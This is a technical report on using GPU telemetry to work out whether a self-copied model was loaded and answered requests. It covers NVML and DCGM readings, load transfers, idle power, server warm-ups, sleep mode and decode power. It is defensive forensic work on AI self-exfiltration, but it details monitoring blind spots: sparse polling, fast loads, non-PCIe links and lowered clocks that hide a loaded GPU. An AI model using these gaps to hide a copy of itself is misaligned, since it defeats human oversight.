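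Even when the record exists, its utilization figure is too coarse to detect a few short answers. The figure is a whole percentage, so for a server that ran for a week, each point represents about 100 minutes of activity. It could be 0 even if the model had given thousands of brief answers. The newer record in NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_v2_t Struct Reference* (2026) adds the number of samples and running sums of utilization, which should make smaller amounts of work visible. None of these fields counts requests.

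### Sample periods and polling intervals

A stored reading depends on the time the value covers and on how often a monitoring system saves it. The polling interval is often much longer than the sample period. The common tools have these defaults:

| Tool | Default interval | Where the readings go |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi in loop mode | 5 seconds | To the screen, unless the user saves them |
| nvidia-smi dmon | 1 second | To the screen, unless the user saves them |
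| nvidia-smi daemon | 10 seconds | To a dated log file on the machine |
| DCGM profiling | 1 second, with a minimum of 100 milliseconds | To whichever program asked for them |
| DCGM Exporter | 30 seconds | To a web address from which another program can collect and store them |

The daemon is an experimental feature that an administrator has to start, but its log files are worth looking for. They are stored in /var/log/nvstats by default. DCGM Exporter is the add-on for monitoring many GPUs at once, and NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* page gives its default polling interval as 30 seconds. Operators can change the interval, and some clusters poll less often. Wassermann and colleagues monitored a cluster in Aachen once a minute.

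With 30-second polling, the stored GPU utilization readings cover at most one second in every 30, or about 3% of the time, and only about half a percent on a GPU with the shortest sample period. The GPU could therefore have been active for much of the time between readings even if the log shows a row of zeroes.

An investigator using DCGM's averages needs to know what period each stored value covers. Suppose a model keeps DRAM activity at 0.6 for two seconds and the GPU is then idle. If the stored value averages over the full 30 seconds, it will be 0.04, which is easy to dismiss as background. If it covers only the last second, it will usually be zero and occasionally 0.6. Loading 15 GB would average 0.5 GB per second over 30 seconds. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes a dashboard that labels a GPU as moving data if its PCIe traffic reaches 1 GB per second or if a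 separate reading, memory-copy utilization, reaches 40%. An average of 0.5 GB per second would not meet the first condition.

If nobody was recording GPU readings, very little of them remains. nvidia-smi can print the minimum, maximum and average of its samples of power, utilization and clock speed, which may help an investigator who reaches a running machine quickly. Restarting the machine unloads the driver and destroys any accounting records, so an investigator should read the totals and the process list before allowing a restart.

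| Reading | What it can show | What it cannot show | What survives if nobody recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory used | How much memory programs hold now | What is in it, or whether the GPU is using it | Only the current value |
| GPU utilization | That the GPU was executing or copying something | How much of the chip was busy, or with what | At most some recent samples |
| NVML memory utilization | That the GPU was reading or writing its memory | How full the memory is, or whether this was loading or decode | At most some recent samples |
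| Power | That the GPU was working harder than at rest | What kind of work it was, or very short bursts | At most some recent samples |
| Clock speeds | A low clock suggests that no program had a context | Whether a fast clock means current work | At most some recent samples |
| PCIe receive and transmit | A large transfer, such as loading weights | Whether the model ran afterwards | Nothing, unless the running total was on |
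| SM activity | How widely and how long kernels occupied the chip | Whether the threads were computing or waiting | Nothing |
| Tensor activity | That the GPU was multiplying matrices | Whether the work was a language model's | Nothing |
| DRAM activity | Heavy reading or writing of GPU memory, as in decode | Which data moved, or whether an outside request caused it | Nothing |
| Total energy | Extra work between two readings, however brief | When in the interval it happened, or what it was | The total since the driver loaded, but no earlier value to subtract |
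| Process list and utilization samples | Which programs are on the GPU, and roughly how busy a lone one is | How programs that run at the same time share the work | The list of processes still running |
| Accounting records | A finished process's peak memory, context time and average utilization | The number of requests, or a few short answers in a long run | The whole record, if accounting was on and the driver has stayed loaded, until new processes overwrite it or someone clears it |

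## Loading the weights and holding them in memory

Loading a model raises PCIe receive traffic while the weights cross the link. It also raises GPU memory use, which stays high until the program frees the memory or exits. An investigator can tell from the traffic when someone loaded a model, and from the memory reading how long it may have stayed on the GPU.

### The transfer

Vadari took one power reading per second while Qwen2.5-7B loaded on an H100, which took 29.7 seconds. For about 22 seconds, the CPU unpacked the files and the GPU drew about 71 watts, the same as with no program on it. Power then rose for about 3 seconds as the weights moved to the GPU, peaked at 124 watts, and settled at about 121 watts.

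The transfer barely shows up in this trace. Power peaked only 3 watts above the level at which the GPU settled, on a card that can draw 700 watts. The other 50 watts of the rise came from the CUDA context and remained after the transfer ended. A program that created a context and loaded nothing would have produced nearly the same step in power.

Moving about 15 GB in 3 seconds is an average of 5 GB per second. Readings were taken once per second, so the burst could have lasted from 2 to 4 seconds, which puts the average between about 4 and 7.5 GB per second. The average would be higher still if setting up the context took part of that time. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 128 GB per second for its PCIe Gen5 link, counting both directions, so at most 64 GB per second can flow towards the GPU. The 5 GB per second average is about 8% of that limit. At full speed, the weights would have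 loaded in about a quarter of a second.

Kabakibo and colleagues got similar speeds with vLLM on another H100 machine. When the files were already in main memory, loading time grew in proportion to model size, from a second or less for models with 2 or 3 billion parameters to nearly five seconds for one with 16 billion. The largest model takes up about 32 GB in 16-bit precision, so its weights loaded at a little over 6 GB per second. At that rate, Qwen2.5-7B would load in about two and a half seconds.

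The total amount of data transferred is often more informative than the transfer speed. If the stored PCIe readings cover the whole load without gaps, an investigator can add them up and compare the total with the size of the weight files. A total of 15 GB is consistent with loading Qwen2.5-7B in 16-bit precision, but also with loading a model with twice as many parameters in 8-bit precision or copying 15 GB of images.

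### Slow and fast loads

Loading speed varies widely with the storage, the loading program and the link. The table gives the average rate at which data reached each GPU, calculated from published sizes and times. The last three rows come from two further studies. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) aimed to speed up the whole start of a vLLM server, and *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to speed up the copying of weights on NVIDIA's GB300, a newer system than the H100.

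| Load | Data per GPU | Time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on an H100, transfer only (Vadari) | 15 GB | 3 s | 5 GB/s |
| 16-billion-parameter model on an H100, files in main memory (Kabakibo and colleagues) | 32 GB | 5 s | 6 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B on four H20s, files on networked storage (Yuan and colleagues) | 118 GB | 162 s | 0.7 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a GB300, standard loaders, files in main memory (Zhu and colleagues) | 217 GB | 45–67 s | 3–5 GB/s |
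| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a GB300, fast loader (Zhu and colleagues) | 41 GB | 0.4 s | 100 GB/s |

The Qwen3-235B row assumes 16-bit weights split evenly over the four GPUs. The load lasted almost three minutes, but at 0.7 GB per second it might not register on a dashboard with a threshold of 1 GB per second, like the Kempner Institute's.

Slow storage is one reason for low loading rates. When Kabakibo and colleagues cleared the files from main memory, so that vLLM had to read them from fast solid-state drives, weights loaded at about half the speed. The difference was larger on the networked storage that Yuan and colleagues used, where the standard loader was 4.5 to 7.1 times faster if the files were already in main memory. The same model on the same machine can therefore produce a longer, shallower ramp in the PCIe readings the first time it loads than the second, so an investigator can't conclude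 from very different load times alone that the models were different.

Using the link's full speed takes more than fast storage. A model's weights come in blocks called tensors, and a large mixture-of-experts model has tens of thousands of them. Standard loaders allocate and copy each tensor separately, which adds overhead every time. Zhu and colleagues calculated that one GPU's share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could cross the GB300's link in about 1.2 seconds, so the standard loaders left the link idle for more than 97% of the loading time. Their loader puts all the weights in one continuous block and copies it in a single transfer, which cut the time for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 20.1 seconds to 0.4.

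The loader also changes the shape of the ramp. vLLM's default memory-mapping tends to spread the PCIe traffic over the whole load. Its documentation lists an "eager" option that reads each file into main memory before loading from it, so there can be a quiet period before the traffic starts, similar to the one in Vadari's trace. Kabakibo and colleagues found that Tensorizer, a loader with its own file format, took 53 to 60% as long as the standard loader.

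A load as short as 0.4 seconds can easily fall between two stored readings. The rise in memory use may then be the only sign of the load, because it remains after the load ends.

Some loads leave little or no trace in the PCIe readings, even with perfect monitoring. On the GB300, main memory connects to the GPU over a chip-to-chip link instead of PCIe. NVIDIA's GH200 has a similar link, which NVIDIA puts at 900 GB per second in total, seven times as fast as PCIe Gen5. Weights can also come from another GPU that already holds them. Zhu and colleagues copied DeepSeek-V4-Pro between machines in the same rack in about 0.32 seconds over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) reports that recent systems fetch even trillion-parameter models from other machines over a fast network in one to two seconds. On a rented PC with one graphics card, the weights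 almost certainly crossed PCIe. In a modern data center, an investigator has to find out what connects the GPUs before treating flat PCIe readings as evidence that nobody loaded a model.

In some services, a load is a sign that a request arrived. Yuan and colleagues describe providers that keep only some of their models on GPUs and load the others when a user asks for them. But a crash, an update or an expected rise in demand can also trigger a load, and a user's request may fail before the model is ready. An investigator would need to know how the operator had configured the service. On a machine where an agent installed vLLM by hand, loading normally comes before any request, so it isn't evidence that one followed.

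Infrequent monitoring is more likely to record a load than a short answer. Yuan and colleagues measured start-up times of around 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion parameters. Once ready, the models took between 0.08 and 0.81 seconds to produce the first token of a reply to a prompt of length 1,000. With a reading every 30 seconds, at least one would fall within the start-up, while a brief answer would usually fall between two readings. The log would therefore probably show a load and no later activity whether the copy gave a few short answers or none.

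### The memory plateau

Because memory used counts allocated space, how it rises depends on the loader. If a program allocates each tensor just before copying it, memory used climbs along with the PCIe traffic. If it allocates space for everything at once, as Zhu and colleagues' loader does, the reading jumps to its full value before most of the weights have been copied. The reading can also temporarily exceed its final level. On one H20 GPU, Yuan and colleagues' loader used a temporary 4 GB buffer and freed it as soon as loading finished. In a memory log, that drop could look like a program cleaning up after a request.

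Memory use then levels off, at close to the model's size if the program holds only the weights. In Vadari's tests, which held only the weights, Qwen2.5-7B took up 14.8 or 14.9 GB on all three GPU types, including about half a gigabyte for the context. An investigator could make a reasonable guess at the number of parameters from this reading.

vLLM's reserved KV cache makes this guess much harder. The program's current documentation says that by default it uses up to 92% of the GPU's memory for the weights, the cache and working space together. On a GPU with 80 GB, that is about 74 GB. Qwen2.5-7B would need only 15 GB of this for its weights, but a model with 30 billion parameters, which needs 60 GB, would produce the same reading. The plateau depends on the setting and the size of the GPU, not on the model.

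The default differs between versions of vLLM. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for that company's edition, gives 90%, or 72 GB on the same GPU. Operators can change the percentage or override it by setting the cache size in bytes. A reading of 72 or 74 GB on an 80 GB card is therefore a fairly good hint that vLLM is running with its default settings, but a different reading doesn't rule vLLM out.

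The reserved cache is large enough that ordinary use never changes the memory reading. For each token, Qwen2.5-7B stores 4 keys and 4 values in each of its 28 layers. Each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers, so a token takes about 57 kilobytes. Loading the weights leaves nearly 59 GB of the 74 GB, enough for about a million tokens, or somewhat fewer once vLLM has set aside its working space. A thousand-token conversation fills 57 MB of memory that vLLM has already claimed, so the reading doesn't change. It doesn't fall afterwards either, since Liu and colleagues note that inference servers typically allocate the weights and the cache once and keep both until they shut down.

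An investigator may still be able to tell the size of the model from a log with frequent readings. vLLM loads the weights first and reserves the cache only after a dummy pass, so memory use levels off near the size of the weights before it jumps to its final level. In Kabakibo and colleagues' tests, the steps in between took roughly ten seconds when vLLM could reuse compiled code from an earlier run. An investigator would see this pause clearly with a reading every second, but would probably miss it with one every 30 seconds.

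In *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a discussion on vLLM's GitHub page, a user loaded a 7-billion-parameter model with vLLM and saw about 23 GB in use, nearly twice what they expected from the documentation of FastChat, another serving program. The reply attributed the difference to the cache that vLLM reserves. Memory readings are more useful for telling whether a model has answered requests when the program allocates the cache as it goes. Such a program starts close to the size of the weights and uses more memory when it processes a long text. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 30,000-token document would add about 1.7 GB of cache. According to Liu and colleagues, the software underneath such programs usually keeps memory for reuse instead of returning it to the driver, so the higher reading can persist long after the answer is finished.

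With such a program, an increase in memory use after loading finishes is some evidence that the model has processed something. It is weaker evidence that the model answered a request, because the program's own warm-up run or a second program on the GPU could cause the same increase. If memory use doesn't increase, that is only weak evidence that the model processed nothing, since a short exchange needs only a few megabytes, which may fit in memory the program already holds.

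GPU memory use can also be lower than the model's size if part of the weights stays in main memory. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model, which needs at least 26 GB, running on a 24 GB GPU. An investigator who looked only for a plateau of 26 GB or more would miss it.

Finally, the plateau doesn't prove that any real weights are in memory. vLLM has a "dummy" loading option, meant for performance tests, that fills the model with random values. The server allocates as much memory as it would for the real model and can run forward passes, but its output is nonsense. This is quite possible on a developer's test machine, but there is little reason to expect it on a machine where an agent tried to copy itself.

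### What idle power reveals

A GPU with a loaded but idle model draws much more power than an empty one. Vadari tested whether the model's weights account for the extra power by measuring how power changes as a program fills more of the GPU's memory.

The procedure was the same on one GPU of each of three types. Vadari first recorded power with no program on the GPU, then created a CUDA context, and then allocated more and more memory in steps without doing anything with it. At each step, Vadari waited a minute for the GPU to settle and took 40 readings over 20 minutes. The results fit a simple formula:

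idle power = base power + a fixed step if there is a CUDA context + a slope × gigabytes allocated

| | H100 | A100 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base power, no context | 71.8 W | 53.7 W | 35.6 W |
| Step for the context | 49.9 W | 26.3 W | 66.4 W |
| Slope per gigabyte | −0.002 W | −0.001 W | −0.002 W |
| Most memory allocated | 64 GB | 72 GB | 40 GB |
| Processor clock, without and with a context | 345 and 1,980 MHz | 210 and 1,410 MHz | 210 and 2,520 MHz |

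The slope is practically zero on all three. On the H100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.002 watts per gigabyte, so 15 GB of weights would add at most 0.03 watts. On the A100, the slope is statistically distinguishable from zero but negative. Storing more data doesn't save power, so the memory can't be the cause. Vadari attributes the negative slope to the card cooling by 0.7 °C during the experiment.

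The line is flat because the hardware must constantly refresh GPU memory to preserve its contents, and it refreshes every row whether or not the row holds anything. The size of the step depends on how fast the processor clock runs once there is a context. The L40S has the highest clock of the three and the largest step, although its power limit is only half the H100's.

Empty allocations might conceivably behave differently from a real model, so Vadari also loaded Qwen2.5-7B. The H100 drew 121.48 watts with the model in memory and 121.51 watts with 16 GB of empty allocations. On the A100 and the L40S, Vadari deleted the weights but kept the same context. Power rose by 0.21 and 0.47 watts, which is within the noise.

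Idle power can therefore show that a GPU holds a CUDA context, but not whether a model is loaded or which one. An H100 drawing 121 watts may hold Qwen2.5-7B, a model four times as large, or just a Python session left open with no model loaded.

Even the context is hard to recognize from power alone if the investigator doesn't know the particular card. The A100 in the main experiment drew 80 watts with a context, while the A100 in the test with the real model drew 105 watts. If a context adds the same 26 watts on both cards, the second would draw about 79 watts with no program running. A reading of 80 watts could therefore mean a context on one A100 and an empty GPU on another.

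Vadari's records from 14 H100s in production show the same problem. The seven without a context averaged 75 watts, and the seven with one averaged 146. This 71-watt gap is larger than the 50 watts in the controlled experiment, probably because it compares different cards. Vadari found that the machine alone could account for about 23 watts. Clock speed is a better guide than power because the jump from 345 to 1,980 MHz is too large to confuse with variation between cards.

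These figures come from one GPU of each type on default settings. Vadari didn't test GPUs with a power cap or GPUs split into several virtual ones, and either could change the size of the step.

### Idle between requests

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, studied the loaded and idle state on a much larger scale. They recorded 756 GPUs of six types in a university cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. Their name for the state is execution-idle, and they count a GPU as execution-idle when a program is resident on it and three conditions hold:

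- All available readings of computing and memory activity are below 5%.
- PCIe and NVLink traffic are each below 1 GB per second, about 3% of the capacity of a PCIe Gen4 link.
- Both of these last for at least 5 seconds without a break.

In jobs that ran for two hours or more, GPUs were execution-idle for 19.7% of the time that a program was on them. (A more detailed table in the paper gives 19.17%.) The share rises to 23.8% if pauses of at least one second count, and falls to 15.6% if only pauses of at least ten seconds do.

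Power stayed high throughout these pauses. In one job on an L40S, the GPU drew around 110 watts while execution-idle and around 35 after the program ended, close to the 102 and 36 watts that Vadari measured on the same type of GPU. Lei and colleagues also left the GPU execution-idle for 2,048 seconds, or 34 minutes, and neither power nor clock speed dropped, so an investigator can't use idle power to tell whether a model has been waiting for ten seconds or half an hour.

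Other hardware behaves similarly. *Tandem* (2026), a paper on running models on a phone's neural processor (NPU), reports that an idle phone with its screen on drew 0.48 watts without a model server and 0.89 watts with the model loaded. The processor stayed at its top clock speed while idle.

However, someone can make a loaded GPU look empty by lowering its clocks. Lei and colleagues wrote a program that did this to an L40S whenever it had been inactive for a few seconds. Lowering the processor clock reduced idle power from 105 watts to 61, and lowering the memory clock as well reduced it to 35, the same as with no program loaded. So low power and a low clock are good evidence against a context only if nobody has changed the clock settings. Memory used and the process list would still show the server.

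Execution-idle is most common in inference servers. In the cluster's serving jobs, GPUs spent 61% of their time in this state, compared with 12 to 13% in training and in batch inference, where a program works through a fixed set of inputs. Lei and colleagues also sent synthetic requests to a Llama model on L40S GPUs, copying the timing and length of requests to services run by Microsoft, OpenAI and Alibaba. In this test they counted all pauses, including those under 5 seconds. The GPUs were idle for 14% of the time with the busiest pattern and 76% with the quietest, which came from a coding service. In most patterns, the typical gap between requests to the same GPU was 4 to 8 seconds.

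Even a server in regular use may therefore look idle most of the time. An investigator who took a single reading from the GPU running the coding pattern would have about a three in four chance of finding it idle. A copied model with one occasional user would be idle far more often. If it answered a hundred requests a day and each took five seconds, the GPU would be busy for 500 seconds, or 0.6% of the day.

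Between requests, a snapshot of these readings looks the same for a GPU whose model has answered queries as for one whose model has never been queried. The weights take up the same amount of memory, and vLLM had already reserved its cache. Power and clock speed depend on the GPU context, which is open in both cases, and utilization and PCIe traffic are near zero. Only temperature might differ, because a GPU takes a few minutes to cool after heavy work, but start-up computation or another program could also have warmed it.

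An interval labelled execution-idle can still contain a short answer or a slow load. If each reading averages over one second, a forward pass that keeps the GPU fully active for 40 milliseconds adds only 4 percentage points to the reading. On an otherwise inactive GPU, that stays below the 5% threshold, so the rule could miss a one-token answer. A load at the 0.7 GB per second of the Qwen3-235B example would also stay below the limit for PCIe traffic, and writing the data would use far less than 5% of the GPU's memory bandwidth.

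Finding a model in memory can be better evidence of use if the program unloads idle models. The app in *Tandem* keeps its model loaded for five minutes after a task and then unloads it. Under such a rule, a model still in memory hours after loading has probably received more tasks, unless a program has been reloading it. A vLLM server with default settings keeps its weights in memory until someone stops the server, so finding them there after a week is no evidence of use.

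The readings just before a GPU goes idle can help show what it was doing. Lei and colleagues grouped the pauses in their cluster by the activity in the ten seconds before each one. In 48% of cases, the GPU had been exchanging data over PCIe, and in 33% it had been computing and using its own memory heavily. A plain script that loads a model and then waits would fall into the PCIe group. A server that has just finished an answer would usually fall into the computing group, but so, probably, would a vLLM server that has just started, because of its start-up passes.

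## Start-up computation before any request

The dummy passes that an inference server runs during start-up are probably the most likely reason an investigator would wrongly conclude that a copy answered a request. They raise utilization, power draw and memory-bandwidth activity, much as answering a real request does. The best way to avoid this mistake is to check when the activity happened, which requires knowing how long start-up lasts and which parts of it use the GPU.

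### vLLM's six steps

Kabakibo and colleagues timed the start-up of 22 models with vLLM 0.10.1.1, mainly on an H100. Llama 3.2 3B took 20.32 seconds in total to start. The table gives the range across models where they reported one. The last column is inferred from what each step does, not measured.

| Step | Bottleneck | Time | Expected GPU readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework start | CPU | Several seconds, about the same for every model | A CUDA context raises the clock and idle power |
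| Tokenizer | CPU | 0.08 s for Llama 2 7B, 0.29 s for Llama 3.2 3B | No change |
| Weight loading | CPU | About 0.5 to 5 s | PCIe traffic, rising memory use |
| Compilation | CPU | About 5 s to trace a 7-billion-parameter model, then 3 to 6 s to load saved code | Mostly idle |
| KV cache profiling | GPU | 0.67 to 0.97 s | A burst of computation, then a jump in memory use |
| CUDA graph capture | GPU | About 0.9 to 1.5 s | A second burst |

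The two steps that run the model take less than 2.5 seconds together, and weight loading takes about 7 to 10% of the total, so the GPU spends most of the start-up waiting for the CPU. When Kabakibo and colleagues recorded CPU use during the start-up of a 4-billion-parameter model, at least one core was always fully busy, and rarely more than two were. If the machine's CPU history survives, a long stretch with one busy core just before a short GPU burst suggests a start-up.

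These times are for a server that has started before on the same machine. vLLM saves its compiled code after the first run, and without that code the 3 to 6 seconds in the table become 11 to 21. A model that an agent has just copied to a new machine would normally start without the saved code, unless the agent copied that too. Start-up time also depends on the vLLM version, and for one model it varied more than fourfold over nine major releases.

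A user's log in *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, shows a much slower case. The user tried to serve a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Compilation took 28 seconds, and the first dummy run took another 54. vLLM then compiled and ran a small helper model that guesses tokens in advance. A few seconds later, start-up failed because vLLM ran out of memory while allocating a KV cache. The main model had run by then, but it can't have answered a request. The log doesn't show how much of the 54 seconds the GPU spent computing.

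### What the dummy passes look like

vLLM uses a profiling pass to decide the size of the KV cache. According to the user who started another forum discussion, *Question about profile run*, this pass contains the maximum number of tokens the server will process in one batch. If that limit is 2,048 tokens, the pass resembles prefilling a document of about 1,500 words, so SM and tensor activity should rise sharply but briefly.

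The burst of computation is probably shorter than the profiling step. Profiling took 0.67 seconds for a model with half a billion parameters and less than 0.8 seconds for one with 14 billion. If arithmetic filled most of that time, the larger model would have taken many times as long. Profiling was also hardly faster on the H100 than on the slower L40S. Most of the step therefore seems to be fixed overhead, although Kabakibo and colleagues class it as limited by the GPU.

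Next, vLLM records the kernels of a forward pass as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can later launch with a single instruction. vLLM needs a separate graph for each batch size, meaning the number of tokens it processes together. Recording these graphs for Llama 2 7B took 0.33 seconds with three batch sizes and 1.8 seconds with 60.

Recording a graph is largely CPU work. Liu and colleagues explain that the CPU steps through a forward pass while CUDA intercepts the kernel launches and records them instead of running them. Before recording, however, inference servers run several real warm-up passes so that GPU libraries can initialize and choose the fastest settings. Most of the GPU activity in this step should come from those passes.

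Like a decode step, a warm-up pass for a small batch reads all the weights but does little arithmetic with them. If a server running Qwen2.5-7B makes one warm-up pass for each of 60 batch sizes, it reads 15 GB of weights 60 times, or 900 GB in all. That is about as much as it would read to generate a 60-token answer, so an investigator couldn't tell from the total which of the two had happened.

Start-up also follows the same order as a request, with a burst of computation resembling prefill followed by one resembling decode. Memory use can distinguish the two cases, because vLLM reserves the KV cache between the start-up bursts, causing a jump in memory use that an ordinary request does not.

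Readings taken every 30 seconds will usually miss the bursts. Even if the bursts fill both steps, they last at most 2.5 seconds, and a one-second utilization sample would overlap with one of them no more than about 15% of the time. The start-up of a small model with saved code is therefore unlikely to produce two or three busy readings in a row, though the start-up of a very large model could well do so. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, took ten minutes to initialize, and note that graph capture alone can take several minutes.

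The general pattern isn't specific to NVIDIA hardware. According to vLLM's documentation for Gaudi, Intel's line of AI chips, vLLM runs a pass on dummy data, allocates the KV cache, warms up and captures graphs, in that order.

### "Application startup complete"

Kabakibo and colleagues end their timing when vLLM logs "Application startup complete", which means it is ready to serve requests. Computation before this message belongs to start-up, because the server was not yet accepting requests. Computation after it needs another explanation, such as a request or a second program on the GPU.

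To use the message, an investigator has to match the times in the server log with those of the GPU readings. The two may use different time zones, and the log lines in the forum example are precise only to the second. A stored reading also covers a period, so if a 30-second average begins before the message and ends after it, the activity could have occurred before or after the message. A server prints the message again each time it restarts, so the relevant message is the last one before the activity in question.

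If nobody saved the log, the jump in memory use can roughly substitute for it. For a small model on an H100, graph capture should end within a few seconds of the jump, so computation ten minutes later almost certainly has another cause. The same rule would be unsafe for a large model like Qwen3-235B.

SGLang, another open-source inference server, prints the same message before its warm-up has finished, so the message does not mark the end of start-up computation on every server. In a sample log in SGLang's *OpenAI APIs* guide, the message appears at 19:50:19. The server then processes a six-token prompt and logs a successful generation request at 19:50:22, before printing that it is "fired up and ready to roll". The log entry looks just like one for a served request, but the prompt came from the start-up routine, so the copy does not yet count as queried.

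The sender's address doesn't reliably distinguish a warm-up request from a real one. SGLang's warm-up request came from 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself. The first real question in the guide came from the same address a few seconds later, because the program that sent it was running on the same machine. A test request from an agent on that machine would also come from that address. For SGLang, the "ready to roll" line is a better boundary between warm-up and real requests.

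### Warm-up in other servers

SGLang runs the warm-up by default, but a launch option can skip it. Another option runs custom warm-up functions before the server starts listening for requests.

SGLang can also run the model long after start-up without a user's prompt. Operators often have a monitoring program call the /health address to check that a server is working, and by default SGLang generates one token each time, though operators can turn this off. A program that checks every ten seconds would cause 8,640 of these generations a day. These checks shouldn't count as queries, because the call contains no prompt and the server supplies the input itself. But they cause forward passes at regular intervals, which an investigator could easily mistake for light use.

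NVIDIA's launch instructions for SGLang include a script that calls /health every ten seconds until the server responds. The script stops at the first success, so it accounts for about one token just after start-up but not for activity hours later.

llama.cpp is a program that people often use to run models on ordinary PCs. Its server also warms up by default, with what the Debian's *llama-server* manual calls an "empty run". The option --no-warmup turns this off. Someone looking at a llama.cpp server should therefore read the command that launched it. With the option present, the first forward pass after loading is much better evidence of a request than it would be otherwise.

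Ollama, another popular program for running models locally, can load a model without giving it anything to answer. Its FAQ recommends doing this by sending an empty request to /api/generate or /api/chat, the same addresses that receive real prompts. A request to /api/generate can also unload a model by setting the time it stays in memory to zero. A record of a call to either address therefore doesn't by itself show that the model received a prompt. The FAQ doesn't mention a warm-up pass or a switch for one, so it is unclear whether loading alone causes a forward pass.

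Ollama unloads a model after five minutes by default, but its FAQ gives a command that loads a model with an empty request and keeps it in memory indefinitely. An investigator would have to check how long Ollama was set to keep the model before inferring anything from how long it stayed in memory. The command "ollama ps" helps by listing the loaded models and when each is due to be unloaded.

### Restarts and sleep

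A full restart of vLLM repeats all six steps. If a supervising program restarts the server whenever it fails, a model that runs out of memory during start-up, like the one on the RTX 5090, could load, compute and crash every couple of minutes. GPU readings would show regular bursts of computation even though the model never answered a request. Between bursts, memory use would fall after the crash and rise again as the weights reloaded, a pattern that ordinary requests to a vLLM server don't cause.

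vLLM also has a sleep mode, which frees most of the GPU memory without stopping the server. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation describes two main levels. At level 1, the server moves the weights to main memory and discards the KV cache. At level 2, it discards the weights as well, so someone has to have them loaded again after waking the server. vLLM (2025) compared both levels with a full restart, using two small models on an A100:

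| | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-3-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Wake from level 1 | 0.26 s | 0.82 s |
| Wake from level 2 | 0.85 s | 2.58 s |
| Full restart | 37.6 s | 58.1 s |

Waking is fast because the program, its compiled kernels and its recorded graphs stay intact during sleep. The weights return to GPU memory, but the server doesn't repeat the dummy passes. A wake-up should therefore appear in the readings as a load with no start-up burst after it. If substantial computation follows within a few seconds, a request is a more likely cause than it would be after a restart. On Huawei's Ascend chips, however, a setting that frees extra memory makes vLLM capture its graphs again on waking.

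A single snapshot of a sleeping server can also be misleading. Most of the GPU memory is free and the weights are not on the GPU, yet the server could be answering questions a second or two later. The process list would still show it. The network controls for sleep work only if the operator launched the server with sleep mode and a developer setting turned on, so an ordinary launch command largely rules out a sleeping server.

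Large transfers can also occur without a restart. Developers who use vLLM during training wake the server and replace its weights with newer ones. SGLang can also load new weights from disk while it runs. A second 15 GB transfer in the PCIe readings therefore doesn't necessarily mean a second start-up, and there may be no second start-up message to match it.

Start-up work can also continue during the first real answer. In the same vLLM tests, first answers of up to 100 tokens took 0.45 and 0.93 seconds for the two models after a warm-up. Without one, they took 2.59 and 6.61 seconds because the server was still compiling kernels and capturing graphs. An investigator who dismissed every such burst of computation as start-up could miss the copy's first answer. Comparing the time of the burst with the time of the start-up message would prevent this mistake.

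### Saved graphs

Several research systems now avoid much of the start-up computation. Foundry (Liu et al., April 2026) runs the normal warm-up and graph capture once and saves the results to a file, including the kernels that the graphs need. A new server then rebuilds the graphs from the file without repeating either step, and the original passes may have run weeks earlier on another machine. Foundry cut the initialization time of Qwen3-235B from ten minutes to 3.9 seconds. Medusa, an older system, avoids only part of this computation because it still runs and records the model's first layer for each batch size.

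Both systems save the graphs. Profiling is a separate step, which Liu and colleagues note an operator can also do in advance. A server with saved graphs and completed profiling could become ready with very little GPU computation. If an investigator knew the server had started this way, the first large burst of computation afterwards would be fairly strong evidence of a request.

So far this matters mostly for large services. Foundry's link to vLLM is a prototype, and an agent that installs vLLM in the usual way would get the ordinary six steps. But if systems like Foundry become standard, investigators could no longer treat a missing start-up burst as a sign that the server never became ready.

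## What token generation looks like in the readings

When a request reaches a loaded model, the GPU's power draw jumps within a fraction of a second. It usually falls somewhat when prefill ends and decode begins, and it returns to the idle level soon after the last token. POLCA, a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues of power use in Microsoft's cloud, described this pattern. Newer measurements are detailed enough for an investigator to estimate how large the jump should be, how long it should last, and whether a given monitoring system would have recorded it.

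### Power

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 runs of vLLM on A100, H100 and H200 GPUs, with a reading every tenth of a second. In these traces, prefill appears as a short burst of high power and tensor-core activity, and decode as a longer stretch with less of both. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) includes a test with little traffic, in which Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 received one request every four seconds on average. Power rose sharply when a request arrived, plateaued during decode and dropped when the request finished.

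Wilkins and colleagues put prefill at 80 to 90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40 to 60%, but they take these ranges from earlier work. On a 700-watt H100, they would mean 560 to 630 watts for prefill and 280 to 420 for decode. The averages that Wang, Singh and colleagues measured don't fit such neat bands:

| GPU | Model and load | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Model loaded, no requests yet | 126 W |
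| A100 | Qwen3-32B, one request at a time | About 350 W |
| A100 | Qwen3-32B, up to 256 requests at once | About 400 W |
| H100, limited to 575 W | Qwen3-14B, 32 requests at once | About 550 W |
| H200 | Qwen3-14B, 32 requests at once, 2,048-token prompts | Close to 700 W |
| Two H200s | Qwen3-32B, bursts of requests | Alternates between about 280 W and 1,100 W in total |

A single request to a 32-billion-parameter model took the A100 to 350 watts, almost 90% of its 400-watt limit, although the model was decoding nearly all the time, so an investigator can't tell the phase from the wattage. The change from the idle level is much more informative. A loaded A100 with no requests drew 73 watts in the same study, so the rise to 350 would be hard to miss in a log with frequent readings.

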